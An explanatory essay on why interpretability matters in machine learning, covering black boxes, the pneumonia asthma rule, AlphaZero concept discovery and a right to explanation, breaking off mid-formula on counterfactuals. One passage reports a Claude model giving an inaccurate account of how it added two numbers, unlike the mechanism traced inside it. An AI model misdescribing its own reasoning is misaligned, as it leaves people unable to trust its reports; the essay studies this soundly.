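# Why interpretability is treated as a scientific and ethical requirement for trustworthy machine learning

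## What a black box is and what it means to interpret one

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. A model here is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Given a photograph, a loan application or half a sentence, it returns a label, a score or the next word. Researchers call a model a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Interpretability has become a large field of research. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) already counted more than 20,000 publications from the previous five years. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) attributes this work to the intuition that understanding models should help make them more reliable, safer and closer to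 human values. Critics hold that thorough testing is enough, or that the successes so far come from models too small to prove much.

### How a network comes by its method

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, whereas a neural network, the kind of model behind today's most capable AI, learns its method through training. Engineers choose the network's layout and the training procedure.

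The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, a small calculation that multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight and adds up the products. In one common design, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A toy spam filter might have a single neuron with two inputs: the number of exclamation marks in an email, and a 1 if the recipient has written to the sender before or a 0 if not. An output of 1 means spam and 0 means harmless. If the weights start at 0.5 and −1, an email with three exclamation marks from someone the recipient has written to before gives 3 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0.5. The email is harmless, so the output is 0.5 too high.

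Training adjusts the weights to reduce such errors. If the error is measured as the square of the miss, it is 0.25 here. Calculus gives the rate at which this error changes with each weight: 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 for the exclamation marks and 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 for the known sender. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, say 0.02 times the rate, which makes the weights 0.44 and −1.02. The same email now scores 3 × 0.44 − 1.02 = 0.30, so the filter has improved without anyone writing a rule about exclamation marks.

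With only two weights, anyone can see that exclamation marks count towards spam and a known sender counts against it. Large networks have billions of weights, and their neurons are arranged in layers, with each layer's activations used as inputs to the next. A weight deep inside multiplies the activation of another neuron, and nobody decided what that neuron should respond to. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Molnar notes in *Methods Overview* (2025), a chapter of his textbook on interpretability, and no person can follow them all. Each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most seem to perform several functions at once, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). An engineer with access to the network can print every weight, but the printout doesn't describe the network's method in terms a person could use. Anthropic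 writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its Claude models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

Training can also produce a bad method instead of a good one when both give the same answers on the available data. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton gives an example in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. If the only orange objects in a collection of images are basketballs, a classifier might learn to label everything orange a basketball. Its score would not reveal the flaw, even on images held back from training, because those come from the same collection.

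### Secrecy, lack of expertise, complexity

People can fail to understand a model for reasons that have little to do with its size. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the nature of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they work.

COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque because it is secret. Only its designers know the formula, as Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, and disclosing it would remove that obstacle. A model can also be opaque because people lack the expertise to understand it. A statistician may easily understand a published credit-scoring formula that means nothing to most of the people it scores, who need teaching or someone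 to explain it. Other models are so complex that disclosure and expertise are not enough. Anthropic's staff have full access to their own models and as much expertise as anyone, and they still describe them as inscrutable.

Rudin and colleagues define a black box as a formula "either too complicated for any human to understand, or proprietary". By this definition, a formula can be a black box because it is complex or secret, but not merely because an untrained reader cannot understand it. Most of the scientific dispute is about complexity, but it is still useful to identify which obstacle applies in a given case, because a secret formula may be quite simple.

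### Ways of interpreting a model

One way to avoid a black box is never to build it. An inherently interpretable model is simple or constrained enough for people to read directly, such as a short list of rules. Rudin and colleagues write the search for one as an optimisation problem, in which the training procedure looks for the model with the smallest value of

average error on the data + C × penalty for being hard to read,

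where C sets how much accuracy the designer would give up for readability. Suppose the penalty is the number of rules and C is 0.01. Five rules that get 12% of cases wrong cost 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. Twenty rules that get 10% wrong cost 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, so the short list wins. The right penalty depends on the field. Using few variables makes a model of patient records easier to read, but nobody would find an image classifier clearer because it looked at only a few pixels.

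A post-hoc explanation leaves the black box unchanged and uses a separate method to explain its outputs. Many of these methods don't examine the model's internal workings. Permutation feature importance, which Molnar describes, shuffles one column of the data, such as applicants' incomes, so that the values are matched with the wrong people, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. LIME takes one decision and fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour on similar cases. The simple model is only an approximation, and Rudin objects to post-hoc explanation in general because it can misdescribe the black box. Faithfulness is the technical term for how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, regardless of how plausible it sounds.

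Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a network's computation from its internal parts. They look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally ("this text is legal language"), and for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out one identifiable task. OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero and studied how one of them closes a quotation in computer code, where a string that opens with a single quotation mark must also end with one. The researchers found a handful of parts that detect which kind of mark opened the string, copy that information forward, and output the matching mark. The circuit still did the task after they removed the rest of the network, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

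A model's post-hoc account of how it reached an answer can differ greatly from the mechanism that produced it. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, one of Anthropic's Claude models described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and found two parallel paths, one computing a rough total and the other the exact last digit. Even on short prompts, their tracing captures only a fraction of the computation.

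Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, while a global one covers the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim give a rejected loan application as a case for a local explanation, and a scientist who wants to know which features govern how galaxies form as a case for a global one. A model can be understandable at one scope but not the other. For example, nobody can take in a decision tree with thousands of branches, but the path a single applicant took through it is a short list of conditions. Local explanations may not hold even for similar inputs, though. Lipton observes that a saliency map, a picture marking the pixels that most influence an output, can change a great deal when a single pixel moves.

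### A word without an agreed meaning

Lipton (2016) wrote that interpretability "has no formal technical meaning". Researchers were calling their models interpretable without saying in what sense. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined, and his reading of the literature suggested the latter.

Some researchers have called a model interpretable if a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Others meant that each part of the model had an intuitive meaning, or that mathematicians could prove things about the training procedure, such as that it always settles on a single solution. A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, has a well-understood training procedure, but with thousands of inputs nobody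 can hold it in mind, and it may then be less transparent than a compact neural network. Its weights can also mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the data also record old age. Human brains have none of these kinds of transparency, but people do explain their decisions afterward, so they are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense.

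The motives Lipton found were just as mixed. Researchers wanted to trust their models. They wanted clues to causes. For example, a simple statistical model might show a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects, and scientists could then test whether the drug causes them. They wanted some assurance that a model would work in conditions unlike those of its training, such as a shop whose products and customers keep changing. They wanted more information than the output alone. Lipton's analogy is a student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper and gets only the name of one conference, which isn't much help. And they wanted to check that decisions were fair, since a program that predicts reoffending accurately may still discriminate by race. Lipton concluded that in all five cases people ask for interpretations because a good test score doesn't measure everything they care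 about. Doshi-Velez and Kim trace this gap to incomplete specification of the problem.

A decade later, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) still finds no agreed definition of interpretability. It proposes that a model is interpretable to a user if the user's reasoning about it reaches the same results as the model from the same inputs, but shows that checking this directly is intractable. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. This is a majority, but too small a one to show a settled usage. It still seems right, as Lipton advised, that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense and show that it is.

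### Trust and warranted trust

Trust was the vaguest of the motives for interpretability that Lipton discussed. He remarked that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose.

According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020), a user trusts a model when she believes it will keep to some "contract", such as scoring credit correctly, and accepts the risk that it won't. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Either can exist without the other. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, which can be tested by making the model's predictions worse and seeing whether the user's trust falls. If she trusts the model because its interface looks polished, her trust won't fall, so it was unwarranted even if the original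 model was trustworthy.

On this account, either a model's reasoning or its record can warrant trust. The reasoning can do so if the user understands it correctly and it fits her idea of sound reasoning, much as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. A good record, like a doctor's years of correct diagnoses, counts only if the past cases resemble the ones to come. Understanding a model's reasoning may not be enough to judge it, since a layperson can follow every step of a small decision tree for an expert task without knowing whether the steps are sound.

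A good explanation does not always raise trust. Rudin and colleagues write that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". The right decision may be not to trust the model. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit model that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. An explanation then reveals that it does well on some groups of applicants and badly on others, so a loan officer would know when to rely on it. Breaking down the test results by group would reveal the same pattern without examining how the model works, but only if somebody thought of the right groups to compare.

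### The argument in premises

The case for interpretability can now go into four lines:

1. A black box gives results without reasons.
2. To understand, improve or trust a system, people need its reasons.
3. Interpretation can supply those reasons.
4. So people should make black boxes interpretable.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and it holds if "reasons" means the reasons that actually produced the answer. This qualification is needed because language models will give reasons for almost anything on request, and the addition example shows that these need not describe the computation behind the answer.

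Premise 2 combines claims about understanding, improvement and trust that differ greatly in strength. The claim about understanding is nearly true by definition, since learning that a model does something doesn't tell a scientist how it does it. The claim about improvement is less clear. Orgad and colleagues complain that current progress in model design comes largely from trial and error, which concedes that engineers do improve systems they don't understand, so the claim has to be that they would do it better or faster if they understood them. A good record may be enough for trust, and *Trust in AI* (2022) denies in its full title that interpretability is either necessary or sufficient.

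Premise 3 is a claim about what research can deliver, so demonstrations on small models are relevant to it. OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit is evidence that interpretation can recover a mechanism, at least in a network that OpenAI describes as much smaller than frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The circuit doesn't support premise 2, the claim that people need reasons, because a few thousand test strings would be enough to show whether that network can be trusted with quotation marks. Orgad and colleagues warn that findings from simplified tasks and small models may not transfer to realistic settings. If every attempt on a frontier model failed, premise 3 would be false for such models, but any need for reasons would remain and go unmet.

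Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if interpretability is worth what is given up for it, and Lipton cautions against giving up predictive power too readily for transparency. The argument also requires "reasons" to mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3, which can't be assumed when the vocabulary is so unsettled. In an example from Orgad and colleagues, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features. She can't use a finding that layers 7 and 9 of the network interact, even if it is true.

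## Why scientists want to understand what a model has learned

### When nobody can write down the whole problem

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a machine learning system needs interpreting only when the formal statement of its problem is incomplete, so that the number the model was trained to minimise leaves out something people care about. Neither training nor the test score will reveal the omission, because both use that same number, but someone who can follow the model's reasoning might notice it.

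They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. A tracking system that combines readings from several sensors may not locate a missile exactly, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and use it in their calculations. Statisticians can likewise estimate the error that comes from training on a small sample. But an incomplete specification biases the result by an unknown amount, and collecting more data of the same kind won't help.

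They give five examples. In science, the goal is knowledge, but nobody has a formula for knowledge that a training procedure could maximise, so scientists ask for explanations and try to turn those into knowledge. In safety, engineers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail. In ethics, a lender may want fair decisions but have a notion of fairness too abstract to put into code, and rules that protect particular groups can miss a bias nobody had thought of. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, absorbed gender stereotypes from text, and researchers noticed only afterwards. An objective can also be a poor stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Finally, two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may compete in ways that nobody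 fully knows, so people have to decide case by case. This last example looks the weakest, since engineers can often measure how much accuracy is lost by protecting privacy by training several models, without looking inside any of them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim say that some systems don't need to be interpretable, such as ad servers, postcode sorters and aircraft collision avoidance. They exempt a system if its errors have no significant consequences, or if the problem has been studied and the solution tested in real use so thoroughly that people trust the system even though it isn't perfect. Collision avoidance can qualify only under the second criterion, because its errors can have serious consequences. That criterion is harder to apply, because people can think they understand a problem when they don't.

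Doshi-Velez and Kim describe explanations as one way of exposing gaps in a specification, which leaves room for others. They also observe that research on privacy and some kinds of fairness flourished without interpretability once researchers had defined those goals formally. The need for interpretability should therefore shrink wherever someone completes the specification.

### The asthma rule

A medical project from the mid-1990s shows the effect an incomplete specification can have. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes an attempt to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input a weight.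 AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.

The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about it, and they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in so much danger that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

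A test score could not expose the problem because the goal was to estimate a patient's risk before treatment, but the data recorded deaths after treatment. Suppose that 5% of the asthmatics in the records died, against 11% of the other patients. A model that gives asthmatics a 5% risk is then correct, even on records held back for testing, because the hospitals treated those patients in the same way. But suppose also that 20% of asthmatics would die without intensive care. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, the model would underestimate the risk to the asthmatics sent home by a factor of four. A model that gave asthmatics a 20% risk would be safer for deciding admissions but would score worse on the test.

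Better data would have required doctors to withhold care from people who needed it. The team knew several ways to repair the neural networks, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let the team correct it by changing one weight.

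Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule, but nobody observed it inside one. They reasoned that if the rule-based system had found the pattern, then "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) wrote only "probably". The inference is reasonable, since the networks trained on the same kind of records and fitted them better. Still, a second, readable model exposed the danger, so the case is evidence for having something readable rather than for any technique of looking inside networks.

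The team could have tested a network directly by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, but only if someone had thought of asthma. One of the project's datasets describes each patient by 46 features, which are easy to test one at a time. But they form 1,035 pairs and far more combinations of three or four, and a doctor would have to judge each result. Researchers who can read the model still need that judgement. The rule looked wrong to the researchers, but they needed doctors to explain where it came from.

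Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to this dataset of 14,199 patients with a more flexible readable model. It computes a patient's risk from a sum,

baseline + one term for each feature + one term for each of ten chosen pairs of features,

and each term can be drawn as a graph or a heat map. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best of the opaque methods they ran alongside it. The asthma pattern turned up again. So did two that the researchers had reason to distrust, because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and proposed to remove or edit both terms if further investigation bore this out. Another graph revealed a quirk of record-keeping. The heart rate of 91% of patients was entered as zero,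 which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

The researchers questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they already believed. Scientists also hope that models have found things nobody knows. Chess is a convenient place to check because programs have long played it better than any human and progress is easy to score. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that many human chess concepts could be recovered from its network's activations.

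Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that human players lack. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. From a given position, the search produces a line of play that the program prefers and others that it rates lower. The researchers compared the network's activations along the two kinds of line. They represented a concept as a list of numbers v, one for each activation in a layer, such that

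v · (activations in the preferred line) > v · (activations in the weaker line)

at each move they compared. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A concept can also be something the program avoids, in which case the inequality points the other way. Many lists would satisfy these conditions, so the method favours lists with few non-zero entries, on the view that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant.

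Most patterns found this way could be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first trained another AI system on positions that showed a concept, and kept the concept only if that system got better at playing such positions. They then tested for novelty by checking whether v could be rebuilt more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter.

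Four grandmasters took part, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They tried a set of puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Between the first and last phases, their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

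One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses.

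Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. It had only four players, the new puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have made the players more willing to try strange moves. All four received the same kind of training, so the scores can't distinguish these explanations from real learning of the concepts. It is also unclear how much the players understood. They learned from examples, without any label or description of the concept, and the researchers themselves found it hard to say what the examples had in common. A player can acquire a skill this way without being able to describe it, and that may be enough for playing chess.

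### Correct answers that nobody understands

Scientists usually have to state what they have learned. Mario Krenn, who works on AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. He finds this unacceptable because he thinks the whole goal of physics is understanding from first principles, and he calls the prospect the "dystopia of future science". Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports the quotation, which comes from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. Even formulas extracted from a trained network might not help if they made no sense to people. However, Krenn thinks that new tools, perhaps built with AI, could break solutions that physicists cannot understand into manageable pieces.

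The chess study offers scientists only limited reassurance. According to Newsroom America's summary, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be dissatisfied with a method they couldn't explain to their peers. A physicist who had developed a feel for a network's answers, as the grandmasters may have done for AlphaZero's moves, would still have little to publish.

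Mathematics in 2026 shows that a proof can be verified without being understood. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, and states that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the ones before. People still have to read the statement of the theorem to make sure it means what they intended, but Lean can then certify the proof even if nobody understands why it works.

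Unlike the pneumonia problem, a theorem has a complete specification, so by Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument nobody needs an interpretation to find hidden errors. The remaining reason to want one is the wish for knowledge, which is their first illustration. Understanding still has practical uses. When an internal Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified its proof and strengthened the result, according to Vassilevska Williams's note on the write-up (October 2026).

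For its 2026 edition, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an optional check of their mathematical rigour by a tool built on Google's Gemini model. Its rules for 2027 address understanding. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The committee evidently thinks the purpose of research includes understanding, so it regards a correct proof as less than a full contribution if its authors can't explain it.

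### Does opacity prevent understanding?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), rejects the assumption behind Krenn's worry, that people can't understand the world through a model they don't understand. She argues that the main obstacle to such understanding is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

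She starts with a simple model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin, standing for people of two races, occupy a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this repeats until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated even though the rule lets a coin stay where it is in the minority. The model explains how segregation could arise from mild preferences, without racist institutions. It doesn't show whether real cities became segregated that way, and studying each coin's path more closely wouldn't help. Answering that question takes evidence about why people move house, and social scientists later gathered some.

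Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding, at least for the mostly white skin it was trained on. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Less evidence supports the patterns it finds, and it seems partly to track doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, so those patterns are best treated as hypotheses for further study. The third guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight one 91% of the time, and a lesbian from a straight woman 83% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation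 and facial features. But the network also picked up grooming and conventions for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Since the three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help scientists understand, Sullivan reasons that opacity isn't what limits understanding.

The comparison shows that understanding how a network works can't replace evidence about the world. Even if the orientation network were perfectly legible, it would still not support the hormone theory. But the comparison is less convincing as a case against interpretability, because scientists have to know what a model relies on before they can gather evidence about whether that matters. The objection to the orientation network, for example, depends on knowing that it used grooming. Sullivan accepts that a model opaque at the highest level would block understanding, but thinks that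 indirect checks, such as saliency maps, usually give enough of an overview. How much of an overview is enough depends on what one wants to understand. A doctor can learn from an opaque network that certain moles are dangerous, but if the network detects them by a visual pattern no one had noticed, someone has to recover that pattern from the network before the doctor can learn it.

In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that a model needs to be more transparent when the inductive risk is greater, meaning the harm that would follow from accepting a wrong conclusion. That seems right for the pneumonia project, where asthmatics could have died if doctors had sent them home because of a mistaken conclusion.

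The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), defends looking inside a model more directly. Her example is the Large Hadron Collider, where software keeps about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second and discards the rest. Physicists have considered handing this choice to neural networks, which are faster, but nobody can reconstruct why they keep a particular collision. Some physicists called the change "a nightmare". Their concern is understandable, since a wrongly discarded collision can't be recovered by analysing the saved ones. Creel adds that, on some leading accounts of scientific explanation, explaining something means identifying its parts and how they affect one another, which a list of inputs and outputs can't do.

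She also argues that transparency comes in three forms, and that a system can have any one of them without the others. Functional transparency is knowing which overall procedure a program follows. Structural transparency is knowing how its code carries out that procedure. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular data and hardware. For instance, cosmic rays can corrupt the data of a balloon-borne telescope, and knowing the procedure and the code would not reveal this. Errors in code can go unnoticed too. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey found some in standard cosmology software only when they compared the results of two packages. Comparing outputs can therefore also catch faults, provided there is a second program that doesn't share them.

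A researcher can trace every activation in a small neural network from input to output and still not know what general rule the network has learned. In Creel's terms, the network lacks functional transparency. The rule-based model in the pneumonia project had this transparency, which is how the team found the asthma rule. To see that the rule was dangerous, they also needed to know how the hospitals had treated the patients in the data, which they could not have learned even with full access to the model.

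## Why people affected by a decision may be owed its reasons

People affected by a decision made using a model may want to know the reasons for it even if they have no interest in how machine learning works. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that institutions often owe them an explanation. One of her examples is IMPACT, a program that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing schoolteachers. The city used its results to help decide whom to dismiss. The program was complex and secret, and dismissed teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

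### What people can do with an explanation

Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to speak up for one's interests while an institution is making its rules, adapt to the rules once they exist, and get mistakes corrected afterwards. A teacher who doesn't know what IMPACT rewards can do none of these. Planning also depends on being able to get mistakes corrected, since people have little reason to spend two years qualifying for a post if they might be denied it because of an error no one can fix.

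Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a restriction on what decision-makers may do. Such a restriction is justified only if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes only burdens that everyone concerned could reasonably accept. She thinks informed self-advocacy is a weighty enough interest in institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid. Courts and welfare offices are clear cases, but she also includes private bodies whose goods are too important to do without. Such institutions lose legitimacy if people can't find out the rules. For example, most people accept that a punishment is legitimate only if the person punished had a chance to obey the law.

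People need a causal explanation to plan, because it tells them what they would generally have to do to get the result they want. If they want to object, they need a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. In 2017 the US communications regulator invited public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all data equally. Vredenburgh points out that a bare question about equal treatment would have baffled many people. They needed to know the agency's reasons before they could judge whether those reasons were good.

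### Would evidence of unfairness be enough?

In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. The employers never explained their decisions, but the test score was enough evidence to start a challenge.

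Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father and wouldn't have known that they could challenge the test. She gives the similar case of an applicant who learns that she was turned down for a job because of her credit score. The applicant probably doesn't know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it. She would need to know the employer's reason before she could say what was wrong with it.

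Behm's case is better evidence that applicants need help than that they need explanations, since a free lawyer might have done as much for the others as his father did for him. Statistics can also expose unfairness before anyone has given reasons, and Vredenburgh describes how US discrimination law relies on such statistics. As a rule of thumb, regulators treat it as a warning sign when an employer hires one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants has a ratio of 60%, and would have to justify its procedure. But that justification would cover only the procedure as a whole, so a rejected woman could not use it to find out whether there was a mistake in her own file.

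### Who bears the cost

The condition about burden is the hardest to meet. An accurate explanation may be too complex for most people to use, and simplifying it may leave out what mattered to the decision. Tailoring each explanation to its recipient would help but would burden institutions heavily. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a general description of the rules and giving people free access to experts who can help them use it.

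An Australian program for detecting welfare overpayments treated a person's yearly income as if it had arrived in equal fortnightly amounts. Suppose a seasonal worker earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The program would record her as earning 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so she would seem to have claimed money she wasn't entitled to. Once campaigners had publicised a general description of the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the program had handled their own case.

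That program was simple arithmetic. For neural networks, Vredenburgh relies on techniques that build a simpler model with explicit rules and test whether its outputs match the network's. She describes such explanations as possible and cheap. Her argument also requires them to be faithful to the network, because she accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, but researchers disagree about whether they are faithful. A borrower who trusted a false explanation might spend a year paying off debts and then find that the network's decision was based on something else.

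The need for experts is easier to establish. When Indiana tried to automate its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing.

Some processes may be too complex for even an expert to summarise accurately. Whether Vredenburgh's right to explanation rules them out depends on what they distribute. If a process imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, it must not be so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply. If people are competing for benefits, a rougher explanation may be enough, because equal opportunity requires only that competitors be equally well placed to understand the criteria. Her argument therefore rules out some black boxes, but more often an institution can keep its model if it gives people a usable account of the rules.

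### For its own sake, or for what it protects?

In this argument, explanations matter because they protect fairness and accountability. Vredenburgh says that someone who learns why the state refused them benefits can't get the refusal overturned without an appeals process. She adds that it is sometimes better to reduce the need for explanations. If only one narrow route leads to a good job, for instance, opening more routes may help people more than advising everyone how to follow the existing one.

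Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, ties explanation more closely to legitimate government, arguing that people must be able to know about the power that governs them and challenge it if need be, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. One could go further and say that giving people reasons is part of treating them with respect, even when they can't act on those reasons. A patient refused a transplant, with no possibility of appeal, might still feel wronged if the hospital gave no reasons. That seems right, but the hospital could meet this complaint by sincerely stating its reasons, without explaining a model's computation.

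*No right to an explanation* rejects the right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. One reason to doubt the right is that self-advocacy fits some decisions better than others. A lender can announce a threshold for borrowers to work towards, but a publisher can't say in advance what would make a manuscript good, and any rule precise enough for authors to follow would probably be a poor guide to quality.

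In medicine, people also argue that consent requires explanation. Hackstadt, in *Beyond Explainability* (2026), argues that a clinician who can't explain how a model reached its recommendation can't obtain fully informed consent to the treatment. This looks too strong as a general claim, since patients can weigh risks, benefits and alternatives without knowing how anyone calculated them. It is more persuasive when a recommendation contains a value judgement, such as putting longer survival ahead of comfort, because the patient might judge differently. Hackstadt also warns that bad explanations can mislead patients. IBM's Watson for Oncology once recommended a drug for a patient whose cancer hadn't reached the lymph nodes and cited a study showing that the drug worked, but the drug is used only when cancer has reached them. Hackstadt would therefore put rigorous testing first and inherently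 interpretable models second, and would not give patients post-hoc explanations of individual predictions.

*Machine learning in medicine* (2021) argues that judicial precedents on medical liability and negligence are compromised if a model's recommendation ranks equally with a human's instruction. In a negligence case, a court asks roughly whether the doctor acted as a competent doctor would have, and her reasons are part of the evidence. Suppose she follows a model's recommendation and the patient is harmed. If nobody can say what the recommendation was based on, the court will find it hard to decide whether a competent doctor would have overruled it. Lawmakers could address this difficulty by making the manufacturer or the hospital pay for such harm regardless of fault. Patients would then get compensation without an explanation, although the hospital would still need to find out what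 went wrong.

### Counterfactual explanations

An explanation can be useful without describing how a model works. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell propose telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the decision they wanted. Suppose a lender computes

score = 2 × income in tens of thousands − 3 × missed payments

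and approves loans that score at least 5. An applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed two payments scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2, so the lender refuses. With one missed payment, she would have scored 8 − 3 = 5. With an income of 55,000, she would have scored 11 − 6 = 5. Either change would have been enough, so someone has to choose which one to tell her about.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell have a computer look for a small change that produces the desired result. It searches for an altered version of the applicant that minimises

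λ × (score of the altered applicant − desired score)² + distance from the real applicant.

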